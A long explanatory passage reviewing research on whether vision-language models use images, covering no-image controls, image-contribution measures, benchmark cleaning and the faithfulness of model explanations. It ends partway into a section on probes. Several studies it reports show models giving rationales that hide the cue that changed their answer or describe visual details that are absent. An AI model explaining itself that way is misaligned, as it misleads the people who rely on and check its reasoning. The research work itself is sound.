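Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, including charts, documents, everyday scenes and maths problems. Each image came with its original question, the "base question". Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions about each image. It wrote three of them from the base question or from simpler sub-questions, and the fourth and hardest from the image alone, so that no wording from the original could carry over.

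The researchers tested eleven models with the images and six small open models without them. The table gives the accuracy of those six.

| Model | Base, with image | Base, without | Hardest, with image | Hardest, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
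| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

Without the images, the six models' accuracy on the base questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. They kept only 10–15% of their original accuracy, so they needed the images for most of the questions they got right. The commercial models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy without images. The question format may explain part of this difference. Asadi and colleagues told models to pick one of the listed options, whereas the models Singla and colleagues tested scored nothing on questions they declined to answer.

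Singla and colleagues conclude that text and general knowledge are not enough to answer these questions. Their experiment shows this only for six models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. They left the proprietary models out of the no-image test because of the cost, and those models may well encode more knowledge that would help them guess.

The results also cast doubt on part of the benchmark's design. The researchers varied the phrasing to control how much the text reveals about the answer, and they treat the lower scores on the new questions as a first sign that these questions resist shortcuts. But the text of the base questions already revealed very little. Between the base questions and the hardest ones, Phi-4's score fell 39.8 points with the images and only 2.2 points without them, so the hardest questions are apparently just harder to answer from the picture.

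Some of these questions may also be flawed. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proposed for the hardest set, compared with 12–22% for the other three. The researchers used the corrected answers for scoring, which helps, but questions that Gemini wrote and then often answered incorrectly may be ambiguous as well as difficult. Reviewers accepted 57% of Gemini's proposed answers, yet the same model scored 35.9% when it took the test. Perhaps its answers vary a lot between attempts, or the reviewers were more lenient than the automatic judge.

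*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable result for GPT-6 Astra, a recent proprietary model. Its 522 questions are about what an image or video implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The model answered 53.6% correctly with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Refusals probably account for some of this drop too, because the model's instructions in the second condition were to admit when it lacked information rather than guess.

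Guo and colleagues asked each question three times, which helps show how much of the remaining 6.6% was luck. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra answered 67 questions correctly at least once, but only four correctly all three times. One question was whether someone rowing had passed in front of a boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" on the first attempt but gave a different answer on the other two.

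### Blank images and wrong images

Some models cannot run without an image, so researchers give them a blank one. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that accept text alone received only the question, and the rest received the question with a uniform grey picture. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the real images and from 49% to 60% without them. Comparisons between models are slightly unfair because the control was not the same for all of them.

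*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped to exactly zero when grey canvases replaced the test images. Random guessing among the possible answers would normally score higher, but the models gave default responses that were not among those answers. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects how the models respond to a blank canvas as well as what they had been getting from the pictures.

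The same model can also respond differently depending on how the visual evidence is removed. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added the option "unknown" to yes-or-no questions about objects. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when the images were three-quarters noise, but never when there was no image. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 78% and 0%. Anyone who tested these two models only by withholding the image would wrongly conclude that they never answer "unknown" when they lack evidence.

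Swapping in another real photograph avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about long conversations in which a user had sent photographs. The model was as accurate with a wrong photograph as with none. Compared with no image, the right photograph raised accuracy by 15.03 points, and an image that kept that photograph's overall statistics but had every object destroyed raised it by 3.47. The difference of about 11.6 points excludes whatever the model can get from general properties of the picture.

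A wrong image can also make answers worse than no image would. *Beyond Words Alone* (2026) tested translation where the text left out part of the meaning. The right pictures raised the average score by 0.23 to 0.30 on the two kinds of item that depended on them, while random pictures lowered the overall average by 0.052 compared with text alone. Comparing the right pictures with random ones, rather than with text alone, would therefore make them look slightly more helpful than they were.

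The replacement image determines what a swap can reveal. If someone replaces a photograph of a kitchen with one of a beach and the model stops mentioning a sink, it may have recognised only that the first photograph showed a kitchen. A kitchen without a sink is a better replacement. If both kitchens have a sink, a model could perceive each one correctly and still give the same answer.

### Hiding part of the picture

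Lan and colleagues first tested models on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph. They randomly deleted image tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the picture, before the tokens reached the language model. Deleting 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

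This doesn't mean that the models could do without three-quarters of the picture. The researchers point out that the encoder mixes information between patches before they delete any vectors, so a remaining vector can contain information from neighbouring patches. A random quarter of the vectors also sparsely covers the whole scene, which may be enough to detect most large objects.

Blacking out 75% of the picture before it entered the encoder did much more damage. Averaged over seven models, accuracy on POPE fell from 95.6% to 78.4%, where chance is 50%. Good vision might produce roughly the same result, although Lan and colleagues consider the fall small given how much of the picture was hidden. A perfect observer who answered "no" whenever the object was out of sight would be right about every absent object, and would score 78.4% overall if some recognisable part of the object remained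 visible in 57% of the pictures that contained it.

The more informative experiments hid the object itself. The researchers took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and covered the object in black, either along its exact outline or with a full rectangle. On average, the seven models answered "yes" 96% of the time for the original pictures, 82% when the black patch followed the outline and 62% when it was a rectangle. A patch shaped like a baseball glove is still a good clue that there is a glove, which probably explains much of the difference between the two patches. The rectangle hides the shape but leaves other clues, such as the player and the field.

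They also had an image editor replace the object with something unrelated. Six models still answered that the original object was there in 27–63% of cases. Some of those answers could be right, for example if a picture contained several chairs and the editor replaced only one. This probably doesn't explain all of them, and the models' tendency to infer objects from the scene could explain the rest.

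A yes-or-no answer hides how close the decision was. Lan and colleagues therefore measured the margin

log p(yes) − log p(no)

where p is the probability the model gives each word. The margin shrank whenever they hid or replaced the object, even in many cases where the answer stayed "yes". To see how this can happen, suppose that the margin falls from 6 to 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only possibilities, the probability of "yes" falls from 99.8% to 73%. The model's support for its answer has weakened a great deal, but a test that records only the most likely answer would find no effect at all.

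### Putting a number on the image's contribution

The same idea works for any statement, including one in a long description. Let y be the answer or claim. The image's contribution to it is

log p(y | image, question) − log p(y | question)

With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats. A contribution of zero means the image left the probability unchanged, 0.7 means it roughly doubled the probability, and a negative value means it made the claim less likely.

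Suppose someone asks a VLM to describe a photograph of a kitchen. These probabilities are invented.

| Claim | What the photograph shows | Probability with image | Probability without | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen has a sink | A sink | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The kettle is yellow with a dented lid | A dented yellow kettle | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 6.9 |
| The kitchen has a sink | No sink | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.9 |

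The image made the claim about the kettle a thousand times more likely but hardly affected the first claim about the sink, which is just as true. A probability can't exceed 1, so the image's contribution can't exceed −log p(y | question). For the sink claim this limit is 0.11, however well the model perceives the photograph.

A score near zero can therefore mean that the model mentioned the sink only because kitchens usually have one, or that it detected the sink in the image but would have given it a high probability anyway. The third row shows how to tell these apart with a photograph of a kitchen that has no sink. The score for the sink claim will be strongly negative if the model uses the image, and near zero if it relies on what kitchens usually contain.

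A high score can also mislead. If a model recalls who painted the Mona Lisa, that claim scores high because the model used the image to recognise the painting. The score measures how much the image mattered to the claim, but not which part of the image mattered or whether the claim describes anything visible.

Refusals distort the second term. Suppose that nine times out of ten, when given no image, the model says that it can't see one, and otherwise behaves as before. The probability that it mentions a sink then drops from 0.90 to 0.09, and the image's contribution rises from 0.05 to 2.4, although the sink is no less predictable than before. One remedy is to leave refusals out of the calculation. Another is to replace p(y | question) with the average probability of the claim over many photographs of other kitchens. This also ensures that the model always receives a normal input.

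### Published versions of the measure

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) calculate this difference for the answer a model gave. They use a heavily blurred copy of the picture as the condition without visual information. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 correctly attributed a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, but answered Vincent van Gogh when given the blurred version.

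The image's contribution to a whole answer is the sum of its contributions to the individual tokens, which can be very uneven. In the Leonardo example, blurring hardly changed the probability of the later pieces of the name, because once the model has begun "Leonardo" the rest follows from the spelling. Low scores for those pieces don't show that the full name was independent of the image, since the image had already influenced the earlier ones. Similarly, if a longer description mentions a yellow kettle in its first sentence, a second mention may score near zero.

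Xing and colleagues also counted the answers whose probability fell by less than 30% when they blurred the image (a contribution below 0.36). The share of such answers ranged from 1.1% to 25.3% across three models and three benchmarks. It was highest for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about pictures that the CLIP encoder has trouble telling apart.

In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) apply the measure to the recorded correct answer instead of the model's own answer, and average it over tokens. They use it to choose training examples in which the picture matters. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", they report scores of 0.923 with a matching picture, 0.409 with a picture of a cat of another colour and −0.520 with a picture of a dog. Among single words, "black" scored 6.08 in one case and "the" scored 0.03.

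Averaging the scores over all tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a high score on a few words. If one colour word in a twelve-token sentence scores 6 and the other tokens score zero, the average is 0.5. Adding twelve predictable tokens that also score zero would halve the average, although the model used the image as much as before. For checking a description, the sum over a single claim is more useful than the average over the whole text.

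Blurring has a drawback too, because it may leave broad areas of colour. A model that can still tell a green field from a blue sea has some visual information, so the difference between its results with the real and blurred images will underestimate what the picture contributed. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, use a uniform grey image instead and add an intermediate step in which they shuffle the patches of the real image. The gain from grey to shuffled measures what the model gets from the patches regardless of their order, and the gain from shuffled to real measures what it gets from their arrangement, which includes reading text.

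Their results show why performance alone doesn't reveal how much a model relies on the image. One small model without a pretrained visual encoder improved its predictions of text about documents by 0.83 nats per token during training. Replacing the documents with grey never worsened its predictions by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from getting better at language. For a model of the same size with a pretrained encoder, the same replacement worsened predictions by 0.82 nats.

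Ge and colleagues note that no model had been trained on a uniform image. When they repeated the comparison with a picture of a different document, the second model's loss was 0.89 instead of 0.82. The choice of baseline changed the figure by about 8% but did not change which model used the documents more.

Other researchers compare the full set of next-token probabilities with and without the image, which measures how much the image changes the model's predictions in any direction. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) relates a divergence of this kind to the information the image carries about the next token, given the preceding text. The relation is exact only if the prediction without the image equals the average of the predictions over all the images that could have accompanied the text. A model that refuses or behaves oddly without an image will not produce that average.

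*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) divides each token's shift by the total for the answer. This is a reasonable way to find the words that depend most on the image, but it can't show whether the answer as a whole depends on the image, because the shares add up to one even when every shift is tiny.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

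Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to stop guesses based on the text from raising benchmark scores. It runs every candidate model on the whole benchmark without images and deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly. It then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. When the candidates were GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, 23–26% of the questions remained in each of three benchmarks.

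B-Clean probably deleted some questions whose text gives no help at all. If three models guess independently and at random on such questions, with five options each, all three will be wrong on 0.8³ = 51% of them. B-Clean would delete the other 49% because at least one model guessed right. With four options, it would delete 58%.

Dividing the number of surviving questions by the chance of surviving gives a rough upper limit on the original number of sound questions.

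| Benchmark | Questions | Left by B-Clean | Chance that a sound question survives | Most that could have been sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 (23%) | 51% | 469 (45%) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 (26%) | 51% | 1,004 (50%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 (25%) | 42% | 1,015 (59%) |

The true numbers are probably lower. In some of the surviving questions, the text did help but all three models happened to answer wrong. Models that refuse to answer or make the same guesses would also delete fewer sound questions. Still, 23–26% could be off by a factor of two as an estimate of the share of questions that require vision. The problem also grows with the number of candidate models. Ten models guessing at random would delete 89% of the sound questions with five options.

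B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. This selection can lower a model's score, whereas deleting sound questions at random would only make the test smaller. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its answers from the test without them might score 44% on the full benchmark but would score zero on the cleaned one. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, slightly below the 20% expected from random guessing. That would make sense if the model often kept the answer the text suggested, so the cleaned score doesn't directly measure how well it can see.

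B-Clean also discards good evidence. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but only 37 of the 240 that B-Clean kept. It was therefore right on about 604 of the deleted questions. It could also have answered at most 456 of these correctly without images. On the other 148 or more, GPT-5.1 was wrong without the image and right with it, but B-Clean deleted them because one of the Gemini models had been right without the image. B-Clean therefore deleted at least four-fifths of the questions on which the image apparently corrected GPT-5.1.

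Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on the full MMMU-Pro disappeared on the cleaned version, where GPT-5.1 trailed by 1.1 points. That gap is about five questions, so even between these two models the new order could easily be chance.

Repeating the image-free test would fix much of this. If a question were deleted only after a model answered it correctly three times in a row, with the options reordered each time, three random guessers would delete about 2% of the sound questions instead of 49%. In Guo and colleagues' data, deleting questions after one lucky answer would have removed 67, while the stricter rule would have removed four.

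### Checking one description

Someone who wants to know whether a description came from a particular photograph can combine these tests to judge each claim in the description separately.

1. Save the image, the prompt and the model's settings, then split the description into separate claims. Check each claim against the photograph and set aside the false ones.
2. Write a neutral question for each remaining claim. "What colour is the kettle?" is better than "Is the kettle yellow?" Use a new conversation each time, so that the model cannot copy its earlier description.
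3. Ask each question 50 times with the photograph, 50 times without it, and 50 times with similar photographs of which the claim is false. Count refusals separately.
4. Estimate the image's contribution. If the interface does not give probabilities, use the share of attempts in which the model makes the claim. A claim that never appears in 50 attempts probably has a probability below 6%, so if it appears in 45 of 50 attempts with the photograph, the contribution is at least about 2.7.
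5. Change the detail itself. If the scene still exists, take a new photograph with a blue kettle in place of the yellow one, which leaves no editing traces. Otherwise edit the image, and ask someone who doesn't know the intended answer what it shows.
6. Cover the detail with a plain rectangle larger than the object. Then cover an equally large area elsewhere, to find out whether the model is reacting to the missing detail or to the rectangle.

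Suppose the model's answer is "yellow" in 47 of 50 attempts with the original photograph, in two with no photograph, and in one with photographs of other kitchens. When a blue kettle replaces the yellow one, the answer is "blue" 46 times. Covering the kettle makes the answer uncertain, while covering part of the wall makes no difference. The colour in the description then depended on the colour of the kettle, as perception requires.

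The results for the sink may be different. If the model mentions a sink in all 50 attempts with the photograph and in 44 of 50 without it, the comparison reveals very little about whether the model used the image. If someone then hides the sink behind a large board and the model still reports one in 40 of 50 attempts, its original claim was true, but it would probably have made that claim without seeing the sink. If the reports drop to three, the model was checking the image for a sink, although its first correct answer didn't show this.

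## Does the model's own explanation show where its answer came from?

A vision-language model writes an explanation in the same way as an answer, one token at a time. The explanation, or rationale, may come after the answer or before it, as in models that reason step by step. With q for the question, v for the image vectors, a for the answer and r for the rationale, the probabilities are

answer first: p(a | q, v) × p(r | a, q, v)

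rationale first: p(r | q, v) × p(a | r, q, v)

A rationale that comes after the answer can't have caused it, since the model is producing text to fit an answer it has already given. A rationale that comes first can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input, but it may not be based on the image. If it contains "I can see three stripes", those words may come from the pixels or from what the model learned about Adidas.

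### Plausible, accurate and faithful

A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, accurate if what it describes is in the picture, and faithful if it reports what led to the answer. Usage varies, and *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" to mean accuracy in this sense.

Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks a VLM, "Is this a death cap?" The model answers, "Yes. It has white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base." The gills and ring are plainly visible in the photo. The model could have produced this reply in four ways.

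| Is there a cup in the photograph? | What led to the answer | The rationale is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The gills, ring and cup | Accurate and faithful |
| Yes | The name "death cap" in the question | Accurate but not faithful |
| No, a curled leaf looks like one | The gills, ring and supposed cup | Inaccurate but faithful |
| No, leaves hide the base | The name "death cap" in the question | Neither |

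Looking at the photograph would reveal whether there is a cup, but not whether the cup had anything to do with the answer.

A rationale can be highly plausible without being accurate or faithful. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, gave five physicians written discussions of difficult cases, half by medical experts and half by an AI system called Dr. CaBot. The physicians identified the source correctly in 26% of 62 trials and rated the AI's discussions more highly. On a separate benchmark, the system answered 81% of text-only questions correctly but 68% of those involving images, a difference that readers could not have detected from the quality of its prose.

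### Correct diagnoses with flawed reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early VLM, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question had a medical image and five possible answers. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason its way to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then judged each part of the model's rationale against the journal's explanation.

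GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% without reference materials, not a statistically significant difference from GPT-4V, and 95.2% with them. But about 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%) came with a flawed rationale. The flaws were in reading the image for 27.2% of the correct answers, in reasoning for 12.4% and in recalling medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

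GPT-4V wrote its description before its answer, so the errors in the description did not stop it from answering correctly. The text of the question may have been enough, or the model may have used something in the image that it didn't mention.

The 35.5% figure is fairly uncertain. Only one physician judged each rationale in the main analysis, and when a second physician judged 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians could also mark a description as partly correct for missing minor details. But those who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so the less accurate physicians may have overlooked some. Nobody judged the physicians' own rationales, which might also have contained errors. Since the study measured accuracy, the rationales without flaws were not necessarily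 faithful.

Later models score higher on these quizzes, but it is less clear that they need the images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, tested models from 2025 on 200 cases.

| Model | Image and text | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 94% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 92% | 89% | 54% |
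| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 90% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues warn that the models may have memorised some cases, which are widely available online. They also read o4-mini-high's reasoning for its 12 wrong answers and attributed ten errors to faulty logic and two to misreading the input. That classification is reliable only if the rationales reflect how the model reached its answers. If the model described the image correctly but drew its answer from the text, the error would look like faulty logic.

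In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that images had a larger effect on questions from the same journal. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. In the models' explanations, they found some correct answers supported by invented visual details, and some careful step-by-step readings of features that were not in the image.

More recent models still make many of their errors when reading images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test built from radiology teaching cases, with an average of about eight images per test case. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.9% and 57.2%. Of the 202 reasoning steps analyzed, 44 contained errors, and about three-quarters of those involved misunderstanding an image.

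### Reasoning about absent images

When Asadi and colleagues tested models without images, the models still wrote out visual reasoning. They seldom mentioned the clues in the question that might have suggested an answer, and instead described an image that would support the answer they chose. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote about real images.

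This comparison rests on the researchers' own reading of the outputs and on published examples. A stronger test would ask readers to sort rationales written with an image from those written without one, without showing them the images. If they did no better than chance, the way a rationale is written would be no evidence that the model had used an image. Readers shown the real image could do better, because a rationale written without it would probably get some unpredictable details wrong.

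### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models about the colour of a polygon and added a cue favouring a wrong option. The cue was a written hint, marks on the image, or both. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple without a cue. With either cue, it called the polygon red and gave an explanation that didn't mention the cue.

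The researchers compared the effects of the cues on 50 scenes that this model had answered correctly without them. When marks on the image favoured a wrong colour, the model chose it in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. When a written hint also favoured that colour, the model chose it in 49 scenes, and all but six explanations mentioned at least one cue. The explanations were more informative, although more of the answers were wrong. But 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the hint, even though the marks alone had misled the model in most scenes.

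Asking for more disclosure didn't improve the answers either. On 40 of the scenes, the researchers told the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the favoured wrong colour 39 times. The marks alone misled some models much more often than others. Qwen3.5-9B followed them in only eight of 48 scenes, but InternVL3.5-8B did so in 31 of 33.

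*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary photographs. The researchers used an image editor to make about 5,300 pairs, each consisting of a photograph and a copy with one object removed, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted between the two. For answer k, let p(k) be its probability with the original photograph and p′(k) its probability with the edited one. The shift is

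½ Σ |p(k) − p′(k)|

which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If explanations were faithful, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

Across eight open models, the size of the shift was only weakly correlated with whether the explanation mentioned the object. When the models reasoned before answering, the average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it was 0.30 and 0.26. Even at 0.30, mentions account for only about 9% of the variation in the shifts. Some explanations left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a great deal, and others mentioned one whose removal hardly changed them.

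Explanations were more faithful when they came after the answer, too late to affect it. One possible reason is that a model that has already answered can select the objects that best support that answer. Another is noise in the measurement. As a control, the researchers took 500 of the pairs and had the editor reproduce the original photograph without removing anything. For one model, this caused a shift 57% as large as removing an object did when the model reasoned first, and 36% as large when it answered first. Reasoning that varies from one version of a photograph to the next would weaken the correlation even if each rationale were faithful.

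### Longer reasoning and hallucination

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model check the picture more carefully. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five tests of perception and hallucination, the reasoning models did worse overall than the originals, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One of them counted four people as three. The reasoning models also gave less weight to the image tokens and more to the instructions, especially as the reasoning grew longer.

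The reasoning models had also been trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that length was the cause. The researchers therefore varied the length within each model by adjusting its internal activations. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. It peaked at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on maths problems, but leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both. These results suggest that a moderate amount of reasoning is best, and are compatible with the small gain that Alzahrani and colleagues found on altered pictures when they switched reasoning on.

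A model may also stop using the image partway through. *GeoReason* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing the image midway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on difficult visual maths problems only slightly, from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model may have hardly been using the image, or it may have already written down what it needed, as a person who has copied the measurements from a diagram can finish the calculation without it.

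A mistake in copying may go uncorrected. Yao and colleagues found that giving models an expert's description of each medical image improved their diagnoses, while using the models' own descriptions helped little or lowered accuracy. They also found that longer reasoning helped only when the initial reading of the images was reliable. Showing the image again may help correct early mistakes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), doing this at regular intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning.

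### What a crop proves

Some models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and software cuts out that region, enlarges it and returns it to the model as a new image. If the model crops a road sign and then gives the correct speed limit, the crop looks like a record of how it found the answer.

Researchers judge such crops by different standards. *FaithEyes* (2026) counts a crop as faithful if it contains the object in question and is reasonably focused on it, which tests whether the model looked in the right place. *R²* (2026) judges whether the crop was necessary, meaning that it revealed a relevant detail that was hard to make out before. According to its annotator instructions, neither a correct answer nor a crop of the right region proves that the crop was necessary. If the speed limit was already legible in the full picture, the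 model could have read it there and cropped the sign afterwards.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether crops affected the answers of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by replacing the crops with ones from the wrong part of the image. They used V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. In a separate test, they kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

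| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |

The effects of the wrong crops were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that the models largely ignored the crops, and they attribute this to training that rewarded cropping whether or not the crop was useful.

However, the experiment kept the written reasoning fixed when it replaced the crops. Suppose the model had zoomed in on a flag and then written "the flag is green". Replacing the crop would leave those words in place, and the model could repeat them in its answer even if the original crop was the only reason it wrote "green". A better test would replace the crop and have the model regenerate everything after it.

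In a test that doesn't depend on this, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the crops and asked it to answer the questions. It succeeded with 59.4% of DeepEyes' sets of crops and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Some failures may have been GPT-4o's own mistakes, but many of the crops probably didn't show enough to support an answer. When the researchers trained a model with a reward for small crops that were sufficient on their own, the figure rose to 75.9%. Replacing this model's crops lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, still far less than the 17.8 points it lost from mistakes in the text.

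Training a model to crop can also improve its answers without the crops being responsible. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two models throughout such training, both with and without the cropping tool. At each stage, the tool's net effect on accuracy was

share of questions right only with the tool − share right only without it

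Most of the improvement during training also appeared when the tool was unavailable, so the models had mainly become better at answering from the original picture. Training also improved the tool's net effect, mostly because there were fewer questions that the models got wrong only when they had the tool. They improved little at using crops to correct answers they would otherwise have got wrong.

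### When an explanation is evidence

Rationales are still useful because they contain claims that people can check. If a model only answers "death cap", a reader can only check whether the identification is right. If it also mentions a cup at the base, the reader can look for one. If there is no cup, the model has made a mistake, even if the mushroom is a death cap. The prompt in the GPT-4V study asked the model to describe the image. Without that description, the physicians could not have found that the model had misread some images and still answered correctly.

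Accurate rationales can also be a good sign. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to an answer without them, although easy images could explain why both were accurate. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, few of Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of findings received poor ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that it was using the images. This is reasonable evidence to the extent that the questions didn't reveal the findings. Adding the images did not significantly improve GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same exam.

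A rationale becomes evidence of what caused an answer when changing the detail it cites changes the answer in the way the rationale implies. In the mushroom example, someone could ask "What mushroom is this?", so the question no longer supplies the name, and edit the cup out of the photograph. If the model relied on the cup, "death cap" should become less likely. Changing something the rationale didn't mention, such as the colour of the fallen leaves, should have less effect.

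The answer might stay the same because the gills and the ring were enough to identify the mushroom, so it helps to remove the cited features together as well as separately, and to measure the probability of "death cap" as well as the final answer. The model should also write a new rationale for each edited photograph, because it would still read about the cup in the old one. If the new rationale mentions a cup that is no longer there, the original mention, though true, was poor evidence that the model had seen one.

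## What can be learned from inside the model?

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, the vectors it computes between the picture and the answer, instead of relying on the model's explanation. Suppose a VLM answers "blue" about a picture of a blue strawberry. Researchers can check whether the activations encode the colour, find out which tokens the model used when it wrote the word, or change part of the computation and see whether the answer changes.

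### Reading the activations

A probe tests whether an activation contains a particular piece of information. If h is the vector at some layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that the strawberry is blue as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and test the probe on others. If it does well, the vector contains the colour in an easily readable form, but the VLM may never use it.

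Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained such probes on ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Every model's probe scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes did almost equally well whether the model went on to name the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour.

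A VLM normally converts only the last layer's vector into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there. In pictures such as the blue banana, "blue" overtook "yellow" on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The timing did not predict well how often the pictured colour would finish ahead. In LLaVA-OneVision the crossover came at 60% and the pictured colour finished ahead in 96% of cases, while in InternVL2 the crossover came at 66% and the pictured colour finished ahead in only 58%.

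Across the seven smaller models, how strongly a model had encoded the colour hardly predicted its individual answers (AUROC 0.528). The gap between the two logits at the last layer predicted success far better, but this is less informative because those logits determine the answer.

Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the image vectors. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and examined the parts of the picture that the model weighted most heavily when it named an object. When it correctly mentioned a suitcase, the vectors for that part of the picture produced word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". When it mentioned a cell phone that wasn't there, the most heavily weighted part was a blurry patch of ground whose vectors did not produce "phone".

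This might help identify true claims that a model made from habit, such as a mention of a sink when no image vector reads as "sink". But the researchers compared real objects with invented ones, and a correctly guessed sink would count as real. A vector that does read as "sink" does not prove that the model perceived the sink either, because the encoder may have memorised the photograph, as with the patch of water and the dam.

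### Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes* tries to tell from the activations whether a model based its answer on an image it received. Nobody knows for certain which answers were based on the image, so the researchers used substitute labels. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. They labelled the answer "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the image that it was unsure or couldn't answer. They set aside ambiguous cases.

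To stop the probes from just recognising topics, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They kept pairs in which only one of two wordings of the same question about the same picture led to a mirage-like answer. The table shows how often probes trained on these pairs correctly labelled held-out examples, where guessing would be right half the time. The last column is for a simple classifier given only the words of the answers.

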